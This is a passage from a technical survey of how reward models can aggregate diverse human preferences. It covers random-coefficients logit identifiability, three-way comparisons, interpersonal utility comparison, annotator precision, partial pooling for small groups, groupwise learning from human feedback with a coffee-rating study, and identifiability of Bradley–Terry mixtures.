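In population P, suppose A and B differ by 1 in one feature, so that θ is 0.619 for the majority and −2.944 for the minority. The win rate is 50% for this pair, but it changes when the developer compares responses that differ by less or more than 1 in that feature.

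| Difference in the feature | Share choosing the response with more of it | Comparisons needed to tell this from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.3% | 22,500 |
| 0.5 | 47.9% | 2,300 |
| 1 | 50.0% | Impossible |
| 2 | 58.2% | 150 |

The last column uses two standard errors. The average weight is negative, so the shares at 0.1 and 0.5 indicate the correct sign, but the share at 2 does not. Closer pairs are more trustworthy but need far more data, and a developer who doesn't know the population can't be sure how close the pairs must be.

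Economists call this setup the random-coefficients logit model, in which each consumer puts their own weights on the characteristics of products. *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2011) proves that choices among several products can determine the entire distribution of these weights, without assuming its shape. The proof requires characteristics to vary only over a small range, whereas related proofs relied on a characteristic that varies very widely.

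This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem allows a person's utility for one response to be unrelated to their utility for any other. Populations P and Q give identical data on a single pair, but if utility is linear in a feature, their data differ on pairs that are closer together. At a difference of 0.1, the share is 49.3% in P and 50.7% in Q. The linear assumption doesn't provide a sample size that works for every population, because a few people with enormous weights can still be hidden among many who are indifferent.

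The assumption is strong for language models. Although a reward model's final layer computes a weighted sum of features, the assumption also requires that the same features describe every person's utility and that the developer know them before looking at how people disagree. Annotators' habits also matter most for near-ties. If 2% of annotators always picked the response with more of the feature, perhaps because it was longer, the share choosing that response at a difference of 0.1 would rise from 49.3% to 50.3%, and the estimate would have the wrong sign. People may also see no difference between very similar responses and choose at random, which would make the slope at zero too flat.

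If a developer needs only the order of the averages, assuming that people's utility gaps are distributed symmetrically around their mean is enough. The response that wins more than half of the choices then also has the higher average. But symmetry rules out the most troublesome case, where a large group with mild preferences disagrees with a small group with strong ones.

### Choosing the best of three

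*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes showing annotators three responses instead of two, and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features. If half the population has weights θ and the other half −θ, every pair of responses splits 50/50, whatever θ is. Two-way choices therefore can't determine the spread of the weights, so they can't determine the full distribution. However, the average weight in this example is always zero, so the example doesn't show that two-way choices also fail to determine the average.

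A third response makes the spread visible. Suppose a person values one response at u and the other two at 0. The probability that they choose the first is

e^u/(e^u + 2) ≈ 1/3 + 2u/9 + u²/27.

The corresponding expansion for two responses has no u² term. If half the people value the first response at 3 and half at −3, it gets 46.7% of the three-way choices, compared with 33.3% if everyone is indifferent. With two responses, it would get 50% in both cases.

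Using the theorem of Fox and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues state that one choice from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of weights under four conditions:

- each person chooses from at least three responses;
- the responses' features vary freely over some region around zero;
- the weights of the people who see a set of responses don't depend on its features;
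- very large weights are rare enough that the distribution's moments (the averages of its powers) determine it, which is true of normal and uniform distributions, for example.

A developer can satisfy the condition on who sees what by assigning responses at random. But the condition fails if users write their own prompts, since people who ask for technical help probably also want more technical answers. The condition on features is harder to check, because a developer who uses a large network's internal features has little reason to think that real responses vary freely in every direction. If the responses have no known features, adding a third option to each comparison gives only a few more win rates for each set of responses, which in general isn't enough to identify the average.

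Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating how likely each user is to belong to each type and training a policy for each type. The table gives the share of test choices that the best policy for each personality predicted correctly.

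| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known, much more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three responses | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two responses | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One policy, ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Adding a third response improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. But each user still made only one choice, which is very little to learn from, and accuracy stayed far below what was possible with known types. For the third personality, three responses did slightly worse than two, and ordinary DPO did better than both.

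Three-way choices are therefore hard to justify for estimating the average alone. A developer who assumes utility is linear in the features can already recover the average from two-way comparisons of nearly tied responses, and without that assumption, adding a third response doesn't guarantee recovery. Asking annotators to read a third response is more worthwhile when the target depends on how much people differ, as the minimum utility across groups does.

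## Can utilities be compared between people, and which targets need it?

The methods in the last section recover the average by measuring strength of feeling, and they all assume that one unit of utility is the same amount for everyone. We can't check this assumption from people's choices, because choices don't determine each person's zero point or scale. Utilities u with precision β produce the same choices as utilities k·u + m with precision β/k, for any number m and any positive k.

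Collecting more comparisons can't link two people's utilities. Fang and colleagues require a chain of comparisons, and no such chain connects two people, because nobody compares one option as one person experiences it with another option as someone else experiences it.

Better data on how strongly people feel don't fix the zero point of utility either. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the relative strength of preferences, notes that even exact strengths determine utilities only up to an added constant. It adds that when annotators never compare items across two domains, the data give no basis for comparing utilities between those domains. The same problem applies to comparisons between people, because preference data don't link one person's utilities to another's.

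Standard training sets β to 1 for everyone, which already compares utilities between people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* makes this assumption explicit by deriving the model from a random bias added to each annotator's evaluation of a response, with the same spread for all annotators. Two people who each pick their favourite 95% of the time then count as caring equally. But consistency also depends on attention and expertise. The minority in the running example might pick c so reliably because they read technical prose easily rather than because they gain more from it.

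### Same choices, different winners

The table shows which response each aggregate selects in the running example after two changes that don't affect any choice probability. The Nash product multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Here it is (majority's utility)^0.6 × (minority's utility)^0.4, where the exponents weight each group by its size.

| Change to the minority | Average | Minimum | Nash product | Borda score |
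|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | c | b | b | a |
| Add 10 to all utilities | c | a | a | a |
| Halve utilities, double precision | a | b | b | a |

Adding 10 raises every average by 4, to 5.8 for a, 5.5 for b and 6.0 for c, so their order stays the same. The minimum over groups becomes 3 for a, 1.5 for b and 0 for c, because the majority is now the worse-off group whichever response the policy writes. A shift of just over 1.5 would have been enough to move the choice from b to a, and the same shift in the other direction would have moved it to c.

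Halving the minority's utilities gives averages of 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0, so a ranks first. A reduction of just over 10% would be enough. Among single responses, b still has the highest minimum, but in the lottery that is best for the worse-off group, the probability of a falls from 62.5%, with the rest on c, to 45.5%. A smaller scale therefore reduces the minority's influence over the average but increases their influence over the minimum, because they now look worse off.

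### Which aggregates survive which changes

Economists have classified aggregates by which changes to people's utilities leave the aggregate's ranking the same. The table's rows for the average and the minimum follow *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977), which built on work by Amartya Sen. The other two rows follow from the definitions. "Ordinal rules" use only each person's ranking of the responses.

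| Aggregate | A separate shift for each person | A separate scale for each person, with zero fixed | One increasing transformation for everyone | A separate increasing transformation for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimum | Fails | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Nash product | Fails | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Ordinal rules | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

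The average needs comparable gains, so that we can say one person gains more from c than another loses. The minimum needs comparable levels, so that we can say who is worse off. The Nash product needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common scale, since doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every response.

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, response y gives everyone a utility of 2, while y′ gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The two responses have the same average, but y has the higher Nash product and the higher minimum. If we triple the utilities of the second half, y still has the higher Nash product and now has the higher average, but y′ has the higher minimum. If we instead add 2 to their utilities, the averages remain tied, but y′ has the higher Nash product and the higher minimum.

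With at least three options, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that ranking by the sum of utilities is the only rule that survives separate shifts and also meets three conditions:

- the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two;
- an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher;
- exchanging people's names changes nothing.

If each person's utility scale can be chosen independently, as well as its zero, only dictatorship satisfies the first two conditions, which is a version of Arrow's theorem. The minimum has a similar characterisation when ties are broken by comparing the next worst-off person.

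The average needs only gains to be comparable between people, which is one possible reason to favour it. d'Aspremont and Gevers were sceptical of that kind of argument. They thought that once a planner allows comparisons between people, it is natural to compare both gains and levels. But the difference seems real for reward models, because error rates and response times provide at least some evidence about gains, while a comparison dataset contains no evidence about levels.

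Estimating one person's utility doesn't require comparing utilities between people, but averaging within a subgroup does if its members differ. If everyone's utility is multiplied by the same constant, a developer can compensate by changing λ, the weight of the KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues show that, for utilities linear in known features, multiplying the average by a constant doesn't change the set of policies a developer can obtain by varying λ.

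### Why only weighted sums are well defined

Shirali and colleagues argue for the average from the fact that the zero of each type's utility is arbitrary. Suppose a developer knows how every type of person chooses, and combines the K types' utilities for a response into a reward f(u₁(y), …, u_K(y)). Adding a separate constant to each type's utilities doesn't change anyone's choices, so it shouldn't change which responses the reward favours. They conclude that f must be affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the utilities. This rules out the minimum and the Nash product.

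In outline, let u and v be the lists of all types' utilities for two responses, and let c be any list of constants.

1. The constants must not affect the difference in reward, so f(v + c) − f(u + c) = f(v) − f(u).
2. Setting c = −u shows that this difference depends only on v − u. Call it ψ(v − u).
3. It follows that f(v) = f(0) + ψ(v), and that ψ(u + d) = ψ(u) + ψ(d) for any u and d.
4. If f is continuous, only a linear ψ satisfies this equation, so f is affine.

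The proposition requires only that the order of the responses stay the same, but step 1 requires more. If only the order had to stay the same, the exponential of the average would also qualify, because it ranks responses exactly as the average does, even though it isn't affine. The stronger requirement still makes sense for language models, because a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the differences between rewards.

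The argument also assumes that each type's utility scale is fixed. If the scales can vary too, no weighted sum of two or more types' utilities gives a fixed ranking of responses, since halving the minority's utilities has the same effect as halving their weight. The argument also covers only rewards that depend on people's utilities for the response itself. As Shirali and colleagues note, Borda scores keep their order under any shifts. The proposition doesn't apply to them because a response's Borda score also depends on people's utilities for the alternatives.

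### A refusal as the common zero

The minimum can be defended in the same way. Suppose the developer includes one standard response, such as a refusal to answer, among the options for every prompt and sets its utility to zero for everyone. Each person's utility for y then becomes u(y) − u(refusal), which doesn't change when we shift all of that person's utilities by the same amount. The developer can estimate this difference, in units of the person's choice noise, from comparisons with the refusal. The Nash product is then well defined, and so is the minimum if we also accept noise as a common scale.

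However, this assumes that a refusal leaves everyone equally well off. Suppose the majority in the running example finds a refusal exactly as bad as c, while the minority finds it 4 units worse than a. Relative to a refusal, a, b and c are then worth 3, 1.5 and 0 to the majority and 4, 5.5 and 9 to the minority. The minimum is highest for a, so the minority gets its least favourite answer because it has the most to lose from a refusal. The rule therefore favours whoever gains least over a refusal, which may be someone asking out of idle curiosity, while a person with an urgent medical question counts as well off.

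A refusal has to count as exactly zero, because it also isn't enough to assume that everyone's zero lies at the same unknown level. d’Aspremont and Gevers prove that this assumption adds no usable information when each person has their own scale. For example, if we double one person's utilities, add 1 to everyone's, and then halve that person's utilities again, theirs rise by ½ overall and everyone else's rise by 1. Separate rescalings and a common shift can therefore combine to shift people's utilities by different amounts.

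In practice, the utility gap between c and the refusal would also be very hard to measure, because a member of the minority in the example would pick the refusal over c only about once in 8,100 comparisons. On prompts where people think the model should refuse, other responses have negative utilities, and the Nash product makes little sense for negative utilities.

### Harsanyi's argument for the average

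Harsanyi's 1955 theorem derives a weighted sum without starting from the free zeros. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society ranks them by the expected value of some function W, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. It follows that W is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant.

The third assumption means that W depends only on people's utilities. In the running example, a coin toss between a and c gives the majority an expected utility of 1.5 and the minority 2.5, each halfway between that group's utilities for a and c. Society also ranks by expected value, so W for the coin toss must be halfway between W for a and W for c. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so W must be linear in people's utilities.

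The theorem does not determine the weights. If we halve the minority's utilities and double their weight, W stays the same, so "everyone counts equally" has no definite meaning until somebody matches the scales. In the example, the theorem supports c with one choice of scale and a with another.

Mongin (1994) describes the theorem as one of Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism. In another, an impartial observer chooses without knowing which person they will be. An observer with a 60% chance of being in the majority would pick c, which has an expected utility of 2.0, but only after deciding that the minority's 5 and the majority's 3 are in the same unit. The third is a direct argument that comparisons of utility between people have a factual basis.

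Critics have also attacked the assumptions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society might prefer to toss a coin for an indivisible good instead of simply giving it to one person, even if it doesn't mind which person gets it. This preference is inconsistent with expected value, under which a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a related complaint that a sum ignores how utility is distributed.

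Sen and, later, John Weymark questioned whether utilities that represent someone's choices between lotteries also measure how well off that person is. Reward models face a more basic problem, because annotators don't choose between lotteries. Measured in units of choice noise, a minority member's utility for b is 30% of the way from their utility for a to their utility for c. For Harsanyi's theorem to apply to these utilities, that person must be indifferent between getting b for certain and a lottery that gives c with probability 0.3 and a otherwise. Standard comparisons don't test this, but a developer could ask annotators to make that choice.

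### Normalising everyone's utilities

Another option is to make utilities comparable by rule. As with ratings, in the running example, rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 puts response a first, with an average of 0.60, and response c drops to last, with 0.40. Giving everyone's utilities the same mean and standard deviation produces the same order. Under either rule, someone who barely distinguishes the three responses has as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

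The result of rescaling also depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a response d, which the majority values at −3 and the minority at 0. Nobody prefers d to any of the others, but adding it stretches the majority's range, so a, b and c become worth 1, 0.75 and 0.5 to them. The average for c rises to 0.70, while a stays at 0.60, and c comes first again.

The distortion bounds described earlier use a weaker normalisation. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 but don't have to span the whole range, so people can still differ in how much they care.

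*PEBS* (2026) adjusts for differences in how each person uses a rating scale. It uses empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which pulls individual estimates towards the group pattern, usually more strongly for people with little data. This can correct for unusual rating habits, but we can't tell from ratings alone whether someone uses the whole scale out of habit or because they feel more strongly.

### Annotator-specific precision

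Instead of assuming that everyone has the same precision, a developer can estimate it for each annotator. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which annotator j picks y over z with probability

σ(β_j·(r(y) − r(z))).

One model gives each annotator j their own precision β_j but assumes that everyone shares the same reward r. Researchers use it to decide which annotators to ask. Relative precision is identifiable because r is shared. If one annotator's log-odds are twice another's on every pair, the first is twice as precise. The overall level of precision is still a convention, because doubling r and halving every β_j leaves the log-odds unchanged.

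When people want different things, this model wrongly treats disagreement as unreliability. Suppose the developer fits it to the running example with one non-negative precision for each group and compares every pair equally often. The groups disagree about every pair, so the best fit uses one group's utilities as the reward and sets the other group's precision to zero, which treats that group's choices as random. The average loss (negative log-likelihood) per comparison is 0.505 if the minority's choices are treated as random and 0.502 if the majority's are. With unlimited data, the fitted model would therefore treat the choices of 60% of people as random and rank c first. If the minority made up 39% of people instead of 40%, the best fit would use the majority's utilities and rank a first, although c would still have the highest average utility.

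Assuming shared rewards is more plausible when experts answer questions that have better and worse answers. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits an offset and a slope for each annotator in a dataset of mental healthcare decisions. It bounds these parameters so that extreme values can't account for contradictory answers, and leaves the parameters out when calculating the final preferences. With this adjustment, the model's top three answers always included the one the question's creator preferred, whereas all five were needed to guarantee this without it. The creator's preference provides a check that has no equivalent when people differ in what they want.

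Giving more weight to consistent annotators isn't neutral either, since they tend to judge harm more strictly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) simulated five-person panels. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, those drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

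### Separating precision from intensity

If both utilities and precision can vary between people, choices reveal only their product, βᵢ·uᵢ. Repeating the question doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate estimate of the same choice probabilities. To separate the two, the developer needs outside information about either utility or precision.

We could estimate each person's precision from control pairs for which everyone plausibly has the same utility gap, such as a correct answer and an obviously wrong one. Suppose that gap is 2. Someone who picks the better answer 98.2% of the time has a precision of 2, and someone who picks it 88.1% of the time has a precision of 1. If both then pick a over c 95% of the time, their utility gaps are about 1.5 and 3. This works only if the control gap is the same for both people and each person's precision stays the same on other questions. Liu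 and colleagues note that many existing methods assume an annotator's expertise doesn't vary with context, which seems doubtful when prompts range from poetry to tax law.

Known margins are another possibility. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* studies noise that varies between prompts, using comparison scores of the form

(reward gap − known margin)/noise scale.

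It proves that the scores determine the scale if and only if no assignment of one number to each response reproduces all the margins as differences. If such numbers exist, the margins cannot be distinguished from differences in how good the responses are.

The same algebra applies to people. Suppose someone's log-odds of choosing A over B are 3, and fall to 2 when B comes with a payment of one dollar. One dollar then equals one unit of choice noise, and the person's preference for A is worth three dollars. If B always came with the dollar, the developer couldn't separate the payment's effect from B's own appeal. This method measures utility in dollars, but a dollar may matter much more to one person than to another. Using response times also requires a common unit, since *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which it describes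 as equivalent to a common precision.

A developer who can't match people's scales precisely can still work out how large an error in the assumed match would change the result. In the running example, a 10% error is enough, so the case for c is fragile. If the minority valued c at 10 instead of 5, c's average would be 4.0, and a would come first only if the minority's true scale were less than 45% of the assumed one. A developer confident that the match was right to within a factor of two could then choose c without knowing the exact ratio between the scales.

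## When can the utilities of subgroups be estimated?

A developer who records which group each annotator belongs to can estimate subgroup utilities by training a separate reward model for each group. But small groups supply few comparisons, and members of the same group can still disagree. If nobody recorded the groups, the developer has to infer them from the annotators' choices, which is possible only under strong assumptions.

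### Small groups and partial pooling

Suppose annotators make 10,000 comparisons of one pair of responses. If they split evenly, the estimated share of comparisons favouring the first response has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A group that makes up 2% of the annotators supplies 200 of these comparisons, so the standard error of its share is 3.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard error of the estimated utility gap rises from 0.02 to 0.14. Real datasets spread their comparisons over thousands of prompts, so a small group may supply none for most pairs.

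The most direct remedy is to recruit more people from the group and give each of them less weight when computing the population's average. When that isn't possible, statisticians often use partial pooling, which combines the group's own data with everyone else's:

estimate = w × (group's share) + (1 − w) × (overall share), with w = V/(V + s²/n).

n is the number of comparisons from the group, s² is the variance of a single choice (0.25 when choices split evenly), and V measures how much the true shares vary between groups. If a group has many comparisons, w is close to 1 and the group's estimate barely changes, while the estimate for a group with few comparisons moves towards the overall share.

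If the true shares have a standard deviation of 5 points across groups, V is 0.0025 and w is 2/3 for the group with 200 comparisons. If that group chooses the first response 60% of the time, compared with 48% overall, the estimate is 56%. The typical error for groups of this size is 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 points when using only the group's own data and 5 points when using only the overall share.

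This improvement is an average over groups, and estimates for the most unusual groups can get worse. If a group's true share is 65% and the overall share is 50%, the pooled estimate averages 60%, and its typical error is 5.5 points, compared with 3.4 without pooling. A developer who wants to protect unusual minorities should therefore be wary of pooling. The method also requires an estimate of V, which is based on how much the measured shares vary beyond what sampling error would produce. This estimate is poor when there are only a few groups.

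A reward model can apply the same idea by giving each group g the reward r(y) + d_g(y), where everyone shares r and d_g is the group's departure from it. Training penalises large departures, so the model treats a group as different only when the group's comparisons provide enough evidence.

### Disagreement within a group

Knowing which group people belong to doesn't guarantee that the group's average utility can be identified. A group can be divided in the same way as population P earlier, in which case its average utility is no more identifiable than P's.

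If everyone in a group has the same utilities, group labels are enough to estimate them. In the running example, the majority picks a over c 95.3% of the time and the minority picks c over a 99.3% of the time. The log-odds of these shares are 3 and 5, which are the true utility gaps.

The label has to be very accurate. Suppose it is correct equally often for the majority and the minority. The developer estimates the gap between a and c in each labelled group from that group's log-odds, then averages the two gaps, weighted by group size. In the true average, c is ahead of a by 0.20.

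| People with the correct label | Estimated lead of c over a |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | −0.30 |
| 80% | −0.39 |
| 95% | −0.42 |
| 99% | −0.17 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

Response c comes out ahead only if the label is correct for more than about 99.6% of people. Members of the minority show how much they care by almost never picking a, but a few mislabelled members of the majority, who nearly always pick a, are enough to hide this. A label that is correct for 80% of people makes the estimate slightly worse than having no label.

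The same label is much more useful for deciding what to show each group. If the developer gives c to people labelled as the minority and a to the others, average utility is 3.04, compared with 2.0 for the best single response and 3.8 with perfect labels. To make this choice, the developer needs only the order of the responses within each labelled group, whereas estimating the population average also requires the sizes of the gaps between them.

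### One policy for overlapping groups

Groups usually overlap. A user can be a woman, over 45 and a beginner at the subject, but the model has to give her one answer. For separate groups, a developer could run NLHF once per group, each time looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average. If the groups overlap, these policies may conflict. The developer can avoid the conflict by treating every combination of memberships as its own group, but six yes-or-no attributes can produce 64 combinations, which leaves about 156 comparisons for each if 10,000 are spread evenly.

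Brodkey and Tamez propose Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. The developer names the groups in advance, and each user makes one comparison. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group its own lottery over the responses and a weight. All the lotteries start equal to the reference policy π₀, and all the weights start equal.
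2. When a user arrives, mix the lotteries of the groups they belong to. Groups with larger weights count more, and the algorithm also takes account of how fast each group is still learning.
3. Ask the user to compare a response drawn from this mixture with another response chosen at random.
4. Raise the winner's score and lower the loser's. Beating a response that the mixture often serves counts for more, after a correction for how likely the pair was to come up.
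5. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery towards responses with higher scores, without exceeding the KL limit. Increase the group's weight if its lottery did better than the mixture, and reduce it if it did worse.
6. After the last user, average the mixtures from all rounds. A new user gets a response from the average for their combination of groups.

One comparison thus updates every group the user belongs to, which is how the method avoids splitting the data.

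The guarantee holds for all the named groups at once. With high probability, no fixed lottery within the KL limit beats the policy by more than a small margin among the members of any group. The margin is the challenger's probability of winning minus its probability of losing, and it is at most

8√x + 8x, with x = (m − 1)·H/(T·p).

Here m is the number of responses, T is the number of users and p is the group's share of the population. H grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so naming many groups adds little to the data needed, but estimating a small group's utilities still takes many users. With four responses, six groups, a 5% chance of failure and no KL limit, the formula requires nearly 11 million comparisons to guarantee a margin of 0.1 (so that no challenger wins more than 55% of the time) for a group with 2% of the population. Naming 600 groups instead of six would less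 than double this number. Like most worst-case bounds, the formula greatly overstates how many comparisons are needed in practice.

As the margin shrinks to zero, each group gets the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the group's own best lottery. Brodkey and Tamez prove that no method can guarantee any named group a better factor in general. In their proof, the group label carries no information about preferences and every comparison is equally likely to go either way, so the groups are no easier to help than the population.

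### Groups that share a favourite

The guarantee improves when the members of a group mostly want the same response. Let the group's residual be the average utility its members would get from their own favourites, minus the average they get from the group's best lottery. With utilities between 0 and 1 and unlimited data, GLHF's shortfall from that best lottery is at most

(¼/ℓ − 1) × residual,

where ℓ is the slope from the earlier distortion bound. If everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to serve it all the time, the residual is zero and the distortion approaches 1. Members can still disagree about the other responses and about how much they care.

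For instance, suppose 95% of a group have the majority's utilities from the running example and 5% have the minority's. Members would get an average utility of 3.1 from their own favourites and 2.85 from response a, the best single response for the group. With β = 5 after rescaling, the bound on distortion falls from 2.53 to 1.16. A developer can therefore do well for a group without a label that sorts people perfectly, as long as most members of each group agree on what is best.

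A guarantee that holds for each of several overlapping groups doesn't automatically hold for the whole population. Brodkey and Tamez describe three equally common kinds of user who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One named group contains the first and second kinds, and the other contains the second and third. If the policy gives A only to the second kind, each group gets half the utility it could have had, but the population gets only a third, because the second kind counts towards both groups' averages. Naming the whole population as another group gives it its own guarantee.

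### The coffee-rating study

Brodkey and Tamez tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or below, parents, and people who work mainly from home. The researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and treated them as utilities. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, which the higher-rated coffee won, with ties broken at random.

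They then measured distortion on people left out of training. In each run they recorded the distortion for the group that fared worst relative to its own best lottery, and they averaged these figures over many runs.

| Method | Mean worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| A random coffee for everyone | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

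A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-off group got about 78% of the utility its best lottery would have given it, and 1.08 means about 93%. Surprisingly, the random coffee did better for the worst-off group than either method that learned one lottery for the whole population. Compared with the random coffee, those two methods raised the population's average but lowered the averages of several subgroups.

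GLHF kept its advantage over NLHF when the simulated choices were noisy. With Bradley–Terry choices at β = 4, its mean worst-group distortion was 1.09, compared with 1.27 for NLHF. With much noisier choices (β of 1 or less), the version of GLHF that compares random pairs did slightly worse than serving a random coffee.

The study is only a first test. The researchers derived the comparisons from ratings instead of asking people to make them, and they used the same ratings to measure utility. They also picked the five subgroups by judgment after looking at preferences in the reserved sample. They chose three from groups whose preferences ran against the overall pattern, for which one shared lottery should do badly. The confidence intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of groups. Brodkey and Tamez call the study exploratory because they had looked at the coffee data before reserving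 that sample. A prompt with four possible answers is also far simpler than a language model's usual task.

### Who picks the groups

GLHF's guarantees cover only the groups on its list. In the coffee study, someone who didn't report their age could count towards the average for everyone but not towards the average for people over 45. A minority that nobody thought to name has no guarantee. Brodkey and Tamez cite an earlier warning from fairness research that good results for broad demographic groups can hide large errors for smaller groups within them.

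Someone therefore has to choose the groups, just as someone has to choose the target. A developer could pick the groups that differ most in a pilot sample, to find people whom a shared policy would serve badly. A regulator or a user panel could instead name groups that deserve protection whether or not their preferences stand out. Adding groups increases the data GLHF needs only a little, so a developer can use both approaches. But every group must be large enough to provide data, and the developer must know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and when the model is in use. That second requirement may be a good reason not to define groups by sensitive attributes such as health or religion.

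A label can reveal a clear difference between groups but still predict individual preferences poorly. Suppose two equally large groups choose the first response 55% and 45% of the time. Knowing someone's group raises the accuracy of guessing their choice from 50% to only 55%. On the earlier scale, where m is a person's tendency to prefer the first response, the group averages are 0.1 and −0.1, so their variance is 0.01. If the total lasting disagreement, τ, is 0.6, the label accounts for 1.7% of it. A developer can calculate this fraction for any label after asking some annotators the same question twice.

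The coffee data suggest that ordinary demographic labels have modest value for the average person. GLHF's distortion, measured against the best fixed lottery for everyone, was 0.992 with all the labels and 1.012 without them, so the labels raised average utility by about 2%. The first figure is below 1 because a policy that varies between users can beat any fixed lottery. The gain could be larger without the KL limit, which prevented the policy from always serving one coffee. The labels mattered much more for the worst-off group than for the average.

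Which labels are useful probably depends on the prompt. In a second study, Brodkey and Tamez had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. They compared each group's average ratings with those of the whole sample. The correlation across pairs of answers was −0.12 for personas without a technical background and 0.996 for both age groups, so technical background mattered a lot and age hardly at all. But this may reflect stereotypes in the model rather than differences between readers. The same weakness applies to the finding that GLHF reduced worst-group distortion from NLHF's 1.36 to 1.07, because the descriptions that defined the groups also produced the ratings.

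### Inferring hidden groups

When the available labels predict preferences poorly, a developer can try to infer groups from people's choices. This is impossible with only one pair of responses, because many different mixtures of types would produce the same win rate. With more responses, a mixture must fit the win rates of several pairs at once, which rules out some mixtures.

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one annotator who chose between numbers from −10 to 10 and favoured two separate regions, around −2.5 and 2.5. A reward model trained on 32,768 comparisons learned both peaks. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that such methods could have trouble with annotators who hold diverse viewpoints, because training assumes that every choice comes from the same preferences.

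The two peaks could also belong to two groups. A simpler version of the example has three options, with L and R as the peaks and M somewhere in between. If one person likes both L and R far more than M and picks L over R 40% of the time, then L and R almost always beat M. If instead 40% of a population strongly wants L, 60% strongly wants R, and each group is indifferent between the other two options, L still beats R 40% of the time, but L beats M only about 70% of the time and R beats M only about 80% of the time. Comparisons with a third option can therefore provide evidence of hidden groups.

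### When a mixture of types is identifiable

Suppose there are K types, and type k has utilities u_k and makes up a share w_k of the population. With β = 1, the share of choices between y and z that go to y is

w₁·σ(u₁(y) − u₁(z)) + … + w_K·σ(u_K(y) − u_K(z)).

This is a Bradley–Terry mixture. With m responses, there are m(m − 1)/2 win rates. With K types, the unknowns are m − 1 utility gaps for each type and K − 1 shares, for a total of K·m − 1. Two types and four responses give seven unknowns but only six win rates, so the data can't determine the types. With five responses, there are nine unknowns and ten win rates. By the same count, three types require at least seven responses. Having at least as many win rates as unknowns is necessary but doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

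Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that five responses are enough to identify the utilities and shares of two types if annotators compare every pair. This identifiability is generic, which means that the data determine the model except for a set of parameter values with measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of hitting. Swapping the names of the types doesn't count as a different solution.

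The proof turns the win rates into a system of polynomial equations. Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check one case with five responses and found exactly two solutions, the true one and a copy of it with the types swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends this count to almost every other case. Each response after the fifth adds equations that are linear in its two unknown strengths, so they almost always have a single solution.

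Rankings contain more information than separate comparisons because each ranking comes from one person. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person picks their first choice with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studied when full rankings identify the types.

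| Data from each person | Types | Responses (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 2 | 5 or more | Generically identifiable |
| One choice from three responses | 2 | 4 or more | Generically identifiable |
| A full ranking | 2 | 4 or more | Always identifiable |
| A full ranking | (m + 1)/2 or more | 2 or more | Not always identifiable |
| A full ranking | At most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! | 6 or more | Generically identifiable |

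The brackets in the last row mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. With ten responses, rankings generically identify up to 24 types, although there are exceptions once there are six types. No similar result is available for three or more types with ordinary comparisons. Zhang and colleagues leave that case open, and Fang and colleagues note that many other questions about these mixtures remain open.

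### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem

If five responses generically identify two types, they also identify the average utility, which is the mean of the types' utilities weighted by their shares. This is compatible with the earlier theorems that no method can recover the average from anonymous comparisons. Those theorems concern methods that must work for every population, whereas generic identifiability allows exceptions.

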